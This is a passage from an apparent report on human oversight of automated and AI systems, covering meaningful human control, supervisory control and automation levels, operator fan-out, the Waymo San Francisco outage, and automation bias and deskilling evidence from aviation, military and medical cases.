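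Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic man might see someone in the street who needs help and accept that he ought to go out, but be unable to do it. His decision-making does not respond well enough to a reason he recognises. They extend the idea from processes in one person's mind to the machines and organisations through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

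The condition they call *tracking* requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The system must also be disposed to behave differently if the reasons or facts were different, so good results alone do not show that it meets the condition. They give the example of an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its photographs, but it relied on the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

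A refund agent could fail in the same way. If nearly all the honest claims in its training data came with a photograph, it might learn to pay anyone who attaches one. Its decisions would look accurate until dishonest customers started attaching photographs too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system based on probabilities can satisfy the condition if it responds reliably enough for its purpose.

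*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects.

The understanding can come before the harm. A drunk driver may be unfit to make decisions when she crashes, but we trace her responsibility back to when she chose to drink, knowing she would drive. With a weapon, that moment might be when a commander decides to launch it or when an engineer makes a decision about its design.

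Meaningful human control requires the same person to understand what the system can do and to accept responsibility for how it is used. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. This leaves a responsibility gap even though nobody intends any misuse. A retailer could have the same gap if the supplier of its AI agent knew that the agent handled recalls badly, while the only manager prepared to take the blame believed that it could handle anything.

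### When one kind of control is present without the other

Neither tracking nor tracing requires an operator to be present during use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a person can be in control without being close to the outcome in space or time. A commander who understands a weapon well, and sends it only where its behavior can track her reasons, might keep meaningful human control after losing contact with it. It is therefore odd that Tsamados and colleagues classify meaningful human control as a type of supervisory control, which relies on a person monitoring the machine.

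Meaningful human control also differs from operational human control when people have bad intentions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who gains a military advantage by using a weapon she knows cannot comply with the laws of war. They count this as meaningful human control because the weapon does what she wants and she is clearly to blame. It would not count as operational human control, which has to keep the system ethical and lawful.

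This verdict is open to question, because the tracking condition refers to the *relevant* moral reasons, and the reasons behind the laws of war seem relevant to an attack. If they count, the weapon fails to track them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that deciding whose reasons are relevant is a moral question on which people who accept the condition may disagree. Anyone who claims a system is under meaningful human control should therefore say whose reasons it responds to.

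Operational human control can also exist without meaningful human control, though the case is less obvious. Suppose a clerk keeps refunds prompt, fair and lawful for a year by catching every improper one. Her manager has assured her that the supplier answers for the agent's mistakes, and the supplier has equally good grounds to think that the retailer does. If nobody involved can see that others may hold them responsible, the tracing condition fails.

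### Four properties for designers

Designers cannot do much with the instruction to "satisfy tracking and tracing", so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties to aim for and illustrates them with an automated car and an AI system that scores video job interviews.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues start with the moral operational design domain, the idea behind the retailer's limit of 20 claims a day for any one product. The car industry's original version covers only the conditions in which the automation *can* function, including road types and weather. They add what it *ought* to do. A hammer can drive a nail or injure a person, but only the first is an acceptable use. For the car, the moral reasons might include safety, shorter journeys and greater independence for older people, and these can conflict.

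Designers then have to make the domain explicit and build limits that keep the system inside it. Geofencing, which confines a vehicle to a mapped area, works for physical boundaries. Moral boundaries are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and cannot easily quantify them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect these boundaries to remain blurred, so they want people to decide when the system should depart from them.

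Another property is that people and AI systems should have compatible representations of the task, their surroundings and each other's abilities. It is dangerous if a driver thinks the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. In hiring, an employer and an applicant may mean different things by "teamwork", and the scoring system may measure a third thing.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also ask for a match between a person's responsibility, authority and ability:

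responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they can control. A manager who approves every hiring recommendation without assessing the candidates has final authority but little ability to use it well. Of the four properties, this one is closest to operational human control because it concerns what a person can do while the system is running.

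The remaining property requires forward and backward links between human decisions and the system's actions. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should be aware of their responsibility when they make it (the forward link), and an investigator should be able to find the human decisions behind any outcome (the backward link). Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, because people must record their decisions so that others can inspect the links.

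In their view, a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but a system that has all four might still fall short. Each property comes in degrees, and they set no general threshold, so designers can use the list to find things to improve but not to tell when they have done enough.

### A hand on the wheel

The automated car in their example can normally complete a whole trip by itself, keeping to its lane and responding to other vehicles and pedestrians. The driver must supervise it throughout and take over when it displays a message and sounds a loud alarm. She does not have to keep her hands on the wheel, and the car does not check whether she is alert. The manufacturer's advertising emphasises how much the car can do alone.

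Suppose the driver of an automated car rests a hand on the wheel while thinking about work. She has the authority and the means to steer, but she has lost track of the traffic, and months of letting the car drive may have weakened her skills. She has very little operational control or meaningful human control. If the car sounds the alarm only at the last second, even an attentive driver may be unable to intervene in time.

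Now suppose her hands are in her lap, but she is watching the road and has time to take over. Like the driver who coasts downhill without touching the brake, she has operational human control as long as she keeps paying attention. The car may also be under meaningful human control if it responds to the relevant reasons and somebody has the understanding that tracing requires.

In some cases, meaningful human control does not require anyone at the wheel. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. They suggest that it could arguably remain under meaningful human control if road designers gave automated cars separate lanes, away from both. If the car needed no driver, its passenger could sleep. The person with the understanding that tracing requires might be an engineer or a road planner. But there would be operational human control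 only if somebody, perhaps in a control room, was following the car and could stop it.

When a car relies on its driver, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers must find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part in practice. Drivers may need new training and licences as a result. A rule that drivers must stay alert shows only what the manufacturer expects of them.

Because the two accounts of oversight treat real-time correction differently, they need separate rows in the table below.

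| Notion | When people act | Who acts | Aim | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational human control | During deployment | One or more operators | Keep the system performant, safe, ethical and lawful | Operators cannot correct the system in time, or do not attend to it |
| Human oversight as Gaube and colleagues define it | In real time or over longer periods | People with an assigned oversight role | Reduce risks sufficiently | Harm remains too likely or too severe |
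| Control as Manheim and Homewood define it | Before or during use | Designers and operators, often through technical limits | Prevent failures | A failure gets past the limits or the person watching |
| Oversight as Manheim and Homewood define it | Mostly afterwards, or at any time through governance | Reviewers, managers, auditors and regulators | Detect and repair failures, and encourage prevention | A failure goes unnoticed, or nobody can reverse its effects |
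| Meaningful human control | At any point from design to use | Anyone who designs, deploys or uses the system | Keep the system responsive to human reasons and a person responsible for it | The system ignores the relevant reasons, or nobody has the understanding that tracing requires |

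## Supervisory control: the operator sets goals, monitors and intervenes

Engineers studied how people supervise machines long before AI agents handled refunds. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how operators could control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, later set out the general model of supervisory control, which Tsamados and colleagues call the predominant approach to human control so far.

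An operator on a ship who wants a seabed vehicle's arm to unscrew a nut could steer every joint herself. She would have to watch each movement, and any signal delay would make her steering late. Alternatively, she could send one command to a computer on the vehicle, which turns the nut, pulls it gently, measures the resistance and turns it again if it is still attached. The computer repeats these steps without her input, so a delay of a few seconds between ship and vehicle does little harm.

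In Sheridan's strict definition, a person intermittently gives commands and receives feedback, while a computer runs a continuous control loop. The computer acts on the task through its motors, measures the result with its sensors and uses those measurements to choose the next movement.

Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into five roles, which follow one another in time. For the nut, they would look like this:

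1. **Plan.** Before the dive, the operator decides which nut to remove and how much force the bolt can stand.
2. **Teach.** She programs the computer with the steps, the force limit and a test for when the nut is off.
3. **Monitor.** She watches the video and the force readings for signs of failure.
4. **Intervene.** When the nut is off, she takes over and sets the next task. If the grip slips, she interrupts the program and gives it a new goal.
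5. **Learn.** She notes that corroded nuts need a different grip and plans the next dive accordingly.

In *Supervisory Control Systems*, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) found supervisory control jobs in nuclear power plants, chemical plants, aircraft, urban transit and hospital patient monitoring. Decisions in these jobs can have very serious consequences, and the operator has to absorb a lot of information quickly and draw complicated inferences from it.

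The undersea operator performs all five roles, but the retailer has divided them among several people. A manager plans the refund policy, the supplier's engineers teach the agent, and the clerk monitors and intervenes. Learning is left to whoever reads the incident log, and it may not happen at all. The clerk may therefore have to judge whether refunds are following the manager's plan without having seen it.

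### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a ten-level scale for how much of a task the operator hands over. Later versions had eight levels.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a finished decision | Everything up to that point |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options | Chooses one |
| 3 | Also suggests an option | Follows the suggestion or ignores it |
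| 4 | Selects an action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if approved | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Selects an action and gives ample warning | Can stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job, then reports it | Finds out afterwards |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports it only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides what to report | Finds out what the computer reports |
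| 10 | Decides whether to do the job and whether to report it | Has no guaranteed part |

An agent that waits for the clerk's approval before paying a refund is at level 5. At level 6, she sees each payment before it goes out and has time to stop it. If the agent sends the money before the payment appears on her screen, it is at level 7, even if the retailer describes her as "on the loop".

The scale combines several things that can vary separately, such as who works out the options, who chooses between them and who finds out what happened. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered designers a more detailed way to decide which functions to automate and how far. They reasoned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

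Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. They rate each one separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. For a £900 television, the retailer might automate the collection of order details and the payment but leave the decision to the clerk. It would still have to choose how much of the analysis to automate.

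The 1978 scale places the clerk who sees "recommended: approve" on her screen at level 5, whether she has examined the customer's photographs or only a one-line summary. The newer model distinguishes these cases because it rates the automation of analysis separately. A retailer that wanted her to form her own view could then automate less of the analysis without making her enter the payment by hand.

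### What the levels leave out

Some critics doubt that the levels have enough evidence behind them. Tsamados and colleagues cite concerns from Endsley and Kaber, and from Feigh and Pritchett, about the scale's usefulness and lack of empirical validation. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with much of Kaber's criticism of the evidence for predictions based on levels. They want researchers to move from constrained, artificial experiments to the problems that designers of real workplaces face. They also accept that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. This would also count against the 2000 version, because it divides work into stages of information processing.

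A level also fixes who does what, although the best division of work may change during a shift. The retailer might put kettle refunds at level 7 because each one is small. During a product recall, it might hold back only the refusals, which would move them to level 5, but the scale gives no guidance on when to switch. Kaber objected that the scale ignores changes of level during operation, and Tsamados and colleagues find supervisory control too inflexible to reallocate tasks when something unforeseen happens. Bradshaw and others questioned how far people and machines can replace each other.

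Kaber also criticized the scale for leaving out moral responsibility. A Level 5 rating means that the clerk approved the refund, but it doesn't establish whether she should be held responsible for it, because she may have had four seconds to decide and a misleading summary to go on.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood trace most of these failures to the levels' omission of orientation, the step of making sense of what one has observed. They see the levels as a simplified version of the strategist John Boyd's loop, in which a person observes, orients, decides and acts. Boyd's original work put almost all of the complexity in orienting, whereas the levels mainly describe deciding and acting. A clerk with the authority and time to halt the agent may still fail to recognise a recall, and the scale does not measure this.

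The objection is less damaging to the 2000 model, which at least treats analysis as a separate function. But the model rates how much of the analysis the machine does, and two clerks who get the same automated summary can understand the situation very differently.

According to Tsamados and colleagues, Sheridan regarded the scale as a rudimentary, qualitative way to think about machine behaviour and human roles, and never intended it as a guideline. In a text published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), he wrote that there is no single model of supervisory control. He compared modelling the operator to modelling "management", where nobody should expect one model to cover everything.

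This partly answers the complaint about evidence, because level 5 involves approval by definition. But an organisation does need evidence if it uses the scale to design a system or assumes that a lower level must be safer.

### How many systems one person can supervise

The retailer also needs to know how many agents one clerk can supervise, and the levels do not help with that. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) gives a formula for how many robots one person can supervise.

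They started from the observation that a robot tends to become less effective the longer its operator ignores it. Its *neglect time* (NT) is how long it can run before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The operator then needs some *interaction time* (IT) to bring it back up. Each robot therefore takes up a fraction of her attention equal to IT ÷ (NT + IT). The number of robots she can handle, which Olsen and Goodrich call the *fan-out*, is one divided by that fraction:

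number of systems = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT/IT + 1

This version of the formula uses interaction time where Olsen and Goodrich used "interaction effort". Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* relates the number of robots one operator can control to a robot's activity time and interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell's *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) applies the version with neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT) to drones.

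If each system runs acceptably for 10 minutes on its own and each interaction takes 2 minutes, one operator can handle 10/2 + 1 = 6 systems. She spends 2 minutes on each and returns to the first after 12 minutes, just as it needs attention again.

She is also busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four of these systems would keep her busy 67% of the time and five would keep her busy 83% of the time, so four is a more sensible limit even if everything runs on schedule.

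In practice, a system that needs attention often has to wait. The operator may be busy with another one, or she may not have noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

number of systems = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With three minutes of waiting per interaction, the same operator can handle 10/(2 + 3) + 1 = 3 systems instead of six.

Both versions assume that the systems are identical and independent. Cummings and Mitchell present their result as an upper limit, not a forecast of what a particular person will manage. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010), Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues point out that the original model also assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator switches from one robot to the next in sequence and false alarms never distract her.

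The times in the formula vary with the number of robots and their surroundings. Olsen and Goodrich note that interactions take more effort as the number of robots grows, partly because the operator has more to remember. Queues should grow too, so a waiting time measured with four systems will probably be too low for ten. Neglect time depends on the surroundings, since a robot among many obstacles needs help sooner. Neglect time can also be a misleading target, because slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time but makes it take longer to get anywhere.

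An operator's trust in a robot also affects how many she can handle, because she will step in early if she doesn't trust it. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore distinguishes how long a robot can run by itself from how long a person *thinks* it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. Its model predicts that this number falls further below the theoretical limit as the gap between the robot's ability and the person's estimate widens.

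### Four drones and twelve people

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version in a simulation. Twelve participants each supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences, in two 30-minute sessions. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, but participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. This happened seven times in the easier session and thirteen in the harder one.

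The participants worked with four different kinds of computer support, three people to each:

- a table of times and targets;
- a coloured timeline with the same information;
- a timeline on which the computer also marked busy periods ahead and recommended changes;
- a timeline with a computer that armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

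The last arrangement is close to level 6 on the 1978 scale.

Including the waiting times lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67% in the harder session. An operator who could handle six drones according to the simple formula could handle only about two to four once waiting was included. The smallest drop, 36%, came with automatic firing, which left people less to do.

Most of the delay came from participants not realising that a drone needed attention. These lapses made up 63% of the waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, while queues caused only a small part. Recommendations could make the problem worse, because people who received them became absorbed in smoothing out the future schedule, lost track of what the drones were doing and then faced long queues.

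The experiment had only three people for each kind of support, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising to other fields. It still gives good reason to distrust any staffing plan that counts only the time an operator spends dealing with problems. For example, a retailer could easily measure how long its clerk takes to correct a refund but miss the much longer time before she notices that it needs correcting.

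### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo employs remote staff to help its driverless taxis. These "fleet response" agents answer questions from the driving software in particular situations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The software drives continuously and the person gives occasional guidance, much as in Sheridan's model. The software also takes over some of the monitoring, because it chooses when to request help.

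On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly one-third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. In some cases, the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

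Waymo did not publish the number of requests, the number of staff or the length of the delays, so its account cannot confirm the formula's predictions. In a hypothetical case where a car normally needs one minute of help every five hours, one assistant can serve 300/1 + 1 = 301 cars. If dark traffic signals reduce the interval to nine minutes, the assistant can serve only 9/1 + 1 = 10. A company with just enough staff for a normal day would then have about a thirtieth of the staff it needed.

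Even this is optimistic, because the formula spreads the requests out evenly, and a power cut affects many cars at once. If 100 cars ask for help in the same minute and five assistants each spend a minute per request, the last car waits 20 minutes for an answer.

Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some of the stranded taxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. He speculated that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could cause worse delays than a staff shortage alone. He also suggested other explanations, including a loss of wireless contact. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had knocked out cellular networks, which would stop a request from reaching even an idle assistant.

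A system's behaviour while it waits for help can matter as much as the length of the wait. A refund can sit in a queue for 20 minutes without much harm, but a car that stops in a junction can hold up an ambulance. Smith argues that a car's level on the industry's scale of driving automation should depend on what it does while waiting. He would put a car at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a suitably safe state. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably more accurate.

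Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the problem an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025) and said it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. Waymo's explanation partly supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts, but it had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet. An assistant could have fallen behind even while answering every question correctly and quickly. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study, said the episode showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

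Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This reduces the need for confirmation, which lengthens neglect time in the formula. Tsamados and colleagues describe a common pattern in which organisations automate more because their operators cannot intervene well enough. That may be sensible here, since a dark traffic light is a foreseeable problem with a clear rule. But the 7,000 crossings are weak evidence for it, because Waymo did not separate the crossings that a person had confirmed from those the cars made alone.

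### Why Tsamados and colleagues call this negative control

Waymo's software sent a request when it needed confirmation. Tsamados and colleagues doubt that systems built on foundation models can do this reliably, because such systems are poor at identifying and communicating what they cannot do. A refund agent may misread a recall notice and keep paying or refusing customers without alerting anyone. The clerk would have to find the error herself, and a screen showing everything relevant about the model's state could easily overwhelm her.

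Tsamados and colleagues call supervisory control *negative control* because it focuses only on correcting a system when something goes wrong. They consider this sufficient for traditional AI and for systems with little autonomy. Foundation models can do far more without help, but they also depend more on people, who have to write the prompts, check the outputs and try again. A copywriter who rewrites her prompt three times to get a usable slogan is doing part of the work rather than correcting a failure. Tsamados and colleagues therefore want positive control, in which people contribute to the system's behaviour throughout, and they look for it in human-machine teaming.

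The label is somewhat unfair to Sheridan, because his operator does more than make corrections. The operator also plans, teaches, and intervenes after a task has gone well to set the next goal. The copywriter is arguably planning, teaching and learning in quick succession, which Sheridan's model allows.

Tsamados and colleagues' argument is stronger for the clerk. Other people set the refund agent's goals and wrote its instructions before her shift began, so she can only watch for mistakes and stop them. If she notices nothing wrong, she has no influence on how the agent treats the next customer.

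## Why people who monitor automation miss its failures

People are bad at noticing the rare mistakes of a machine that usually works. A clerk who can only watch an AI refund agent may lose track of what it is doing, or her attention may fade because nothing happens. She may believe the agent over the evidence in front of her, or forget how to judge a refund herself. These problems often occur together, but fixing one may not fix the others. For example, a well-rested clerk may still have forgotten the refund rules.

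### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems of the person who runs it. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, and she drew her examples from process plants and flight decks. Her argument has four premises:

1. Designers automate the work they know how to automate. People keep the rest, which mostly means monitoring the machine and taking over when something abnormal happens.
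2. The abnormal cases are harder than the ordinary ones. When an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so she needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload.
3. Skill and knowledge fade without use, and newcomers do not acquire them without practice.
4. A machine that does the routine work takes away most of that practice.

The operator is therefore least prepared when her intervention is most necessary. Bainbridge added that the most successful automated systems, in which operators rarely have to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

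Design can do little about the second and third premises, which concern the nature of faults and of human memory. The fourth is the easiest to change, because an organisation can schedule practice even when the machine needs no help. Designers can also partly change the first, either by leaving some routine work with people or by making the process stop safely by itself so that nobody has to take over. Bainbridge favoured automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap. It is possible for a refund agent but not for an aircraft in flight.

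Automation can still do more good than harm, even if it makes staff worse at catching faults. Suppose a plant run by hand has 100 serious faults a year and its experienced staff catch 95 of them. Automation cuts the faults to four, of which the staff, now out of practice, catch two. The plant is safer because two faults a year get through instead of five, even though the catch rate has fallen from 95% to 50%. But a manager who still plans around the old catch rate will expect one uncaught fault every five years, when there will be two a year.

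### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow. Operators build it up as they do a job by hand, but when automation does the job, they have to reconstruct it from a display, often in a hurry.

Bainbridge noticed that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. By the time they took over, they had watched the process long enough to predict what it would do and decide what to do next. An operator who must suddenly respond to an alarm has had no time to do this and must act on very little information.

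Automation can also hide the start of a fault. A controller that keeps correcting for a slow leak will hold the readings steady, and the trend will appear only when the controller can correct no further. A refund agent could likewise hide order database failures by guessing delivery dates, and the clerk would see a normal stream of refunds.

Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment offers some support, since the participants who overlooked a drone were awake and working, but on something else.

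### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots to fly the aircraft by hand at 35,000 feet, at night, while the captain was resting.

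The co-pilots saw inconsistent airspeeds and a series of alert messages. The flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot's steering, kept disappearing and coming back. The BEA thought it might have encouraged the pilot to hold the nose up. A stall warning sounded, at one point continuously for 54 seconds. It later stopped because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers treated it as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed became valid and the warning returned, so the correct action seemed to make things worse.

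The crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but the pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The crew could have recovered by pushing the nose down, but the BEA concluded that they never understood that the aircraft had stalled.

The aircraft left the conditions in which it could fly safely less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, and it crashed about four minutes and twenty seconds after the disconnection. Neither co-pilot had trained in manual handling at high altitude or practised the airspeed procedure there, so Bainbridge's point about practice applies as well as her point about awareness. The accident is much weaker evidence about fading attention, because the autopilot signalled that it had disconnected.

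### When nothing happens for hours

Many failures occur without any obvious signal. Citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But an operator may not notice when the alarm breaks, because they will not watch it closely either after a long period without trouble.

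Suppose the refund agent makes one wrong payment in 2,000 and the clerk sees 250 payments an hour. She can expect one error per eight-hour shift, but by Bainbridge's figure she is properly attentive for only the first half hour. If an update cuts the error rate to one in 20,000, customers are better off, but the clerk can then expect only one error every ten shifts.

Operators also perform worse when overloaded, so a retailer can give a clerk too much work or too little. A staffing plan with enough slack to prevent queues may leave her with too little to hold her attention. Making her keep a log will not help much because, as Bainbridge pointed out, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

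She also described a problem that would remain even if the clerk never tired. Companies often install a computer because it can weigh more information than a person can, and do so faster. The person supervising it therefore can't check in real time whether it has followed its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. A clerk checking refunds this way would approve a wrong one that looked right.

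### Trusting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when the clerk approves a refund for a kettle that the order record shows was never delivered. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt her, as when the clerk ignores a suspicious batch because the agent has not flagged it.

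Complacency is the related habit of checking a system less because it has worked well so far. Unlike fading attention, it can affect a clerk who is wide awake and busy with other things.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how strong the bias can be. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system was simulated, and few hospitals would keep a real one that was wrong in 30% of cases, so the percentages will not carry over to practice.

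Language models make failures harder to catch because they can produce fluent arguments for a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using such models and evaluating their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave 22 physicians unaltered recommendations and gave the other 22 recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

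Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice in half of their cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The loss in the cases with flawed advice may have been about twice as large, since the second group's score also includes cases with sound advice. Using the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group used it.

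The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of the 14 points may reflect help that the second group missed rather than damage from the errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a separate simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. At least some of the damage in the trial is therefore probably real. Correct advice in the simulation made an accurate decision ten times as likely, so telling people to ignore the AI would be a poor remedy.

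### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, and its software classifies them for the operators.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the battery's operators saw a track that seemed to be heading for them, which the software had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that class were very broad. The battery had also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but it received no reply, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment.

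The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had little chance to check the classification with anyone else, because much of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived and they lacked the wider picture of aircraft in the area. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and included little on spotting false alarms.

On 2 April 2003, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense against the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for, but in 2003 there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. The task force wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

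The Tornado case is only partly an example of automation bias, though writers often use these shootings to illustrate it. The bias involves discounting contrary evidence, and this crew received almost none. A more sceptical crew would have seen the same screen, had the same minute to decide, and risked their own lives by waiting. More involvement would help an operator in that position only if it came with an independent source of information about the target.

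### Losing the skill

Bainbridge observed that an experienced operator changes a process with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After months of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. She also worried that the operators of her day relied on skills from running their plants by hand, and that their successors would never have those skills. Similarly, a clerk who joins the retailer after it starts using the agent may never have decided a refund alone.

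The best-known recent evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The AI highlights suspicious spots on the endoscopist's screen. After introducing it, the centres switched it on or off according to the date.

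The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, compared only colonoscopies performed without AI, in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. It covered 1,443 patients and 19 endoscopists, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

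Because the study was observational, something other than AI may explain the drop. The two groups of patients differed in age and sex, although an analysis that adjusted for both still found a decline. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this extra work might have caused the decline. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which could be a return to their usual level after an unusually high period. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

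The detection rate with AI is another reason for caution about the study. Endoscopists using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. Loss of unaided skill alone would not obviously lower the detection rate when the AI was on. Either the AI made up for only part of the loss, or the patients and the workload had changed too. Budzyń and colleagues infer from the same numbers that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in their comparison groups had got worse.

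Even if AI did cause the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The endoscopists had on average 27.6 years of experience, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such people would hardly change over a few months. They use this to argue against time alone as the cause, but it also counts against a rapid loss of skill. They suggest that doctors come to over-rely on the AI and are then less motivated and less focused without it, which would be complacency that persists when the AI is off. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI.

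*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports the opposite result. One centre installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms, and researchers tracked adenoma detection there from January 2021 to December 2023. They analysed 4,712 patients, half of them examined without the software. Detection rates in those unaided examinations did not fall, and endoscopists who had started with high rates maintained them. This study is also observational, and one centre may be unusual, but it followed doctors for much longer than the Polish study.

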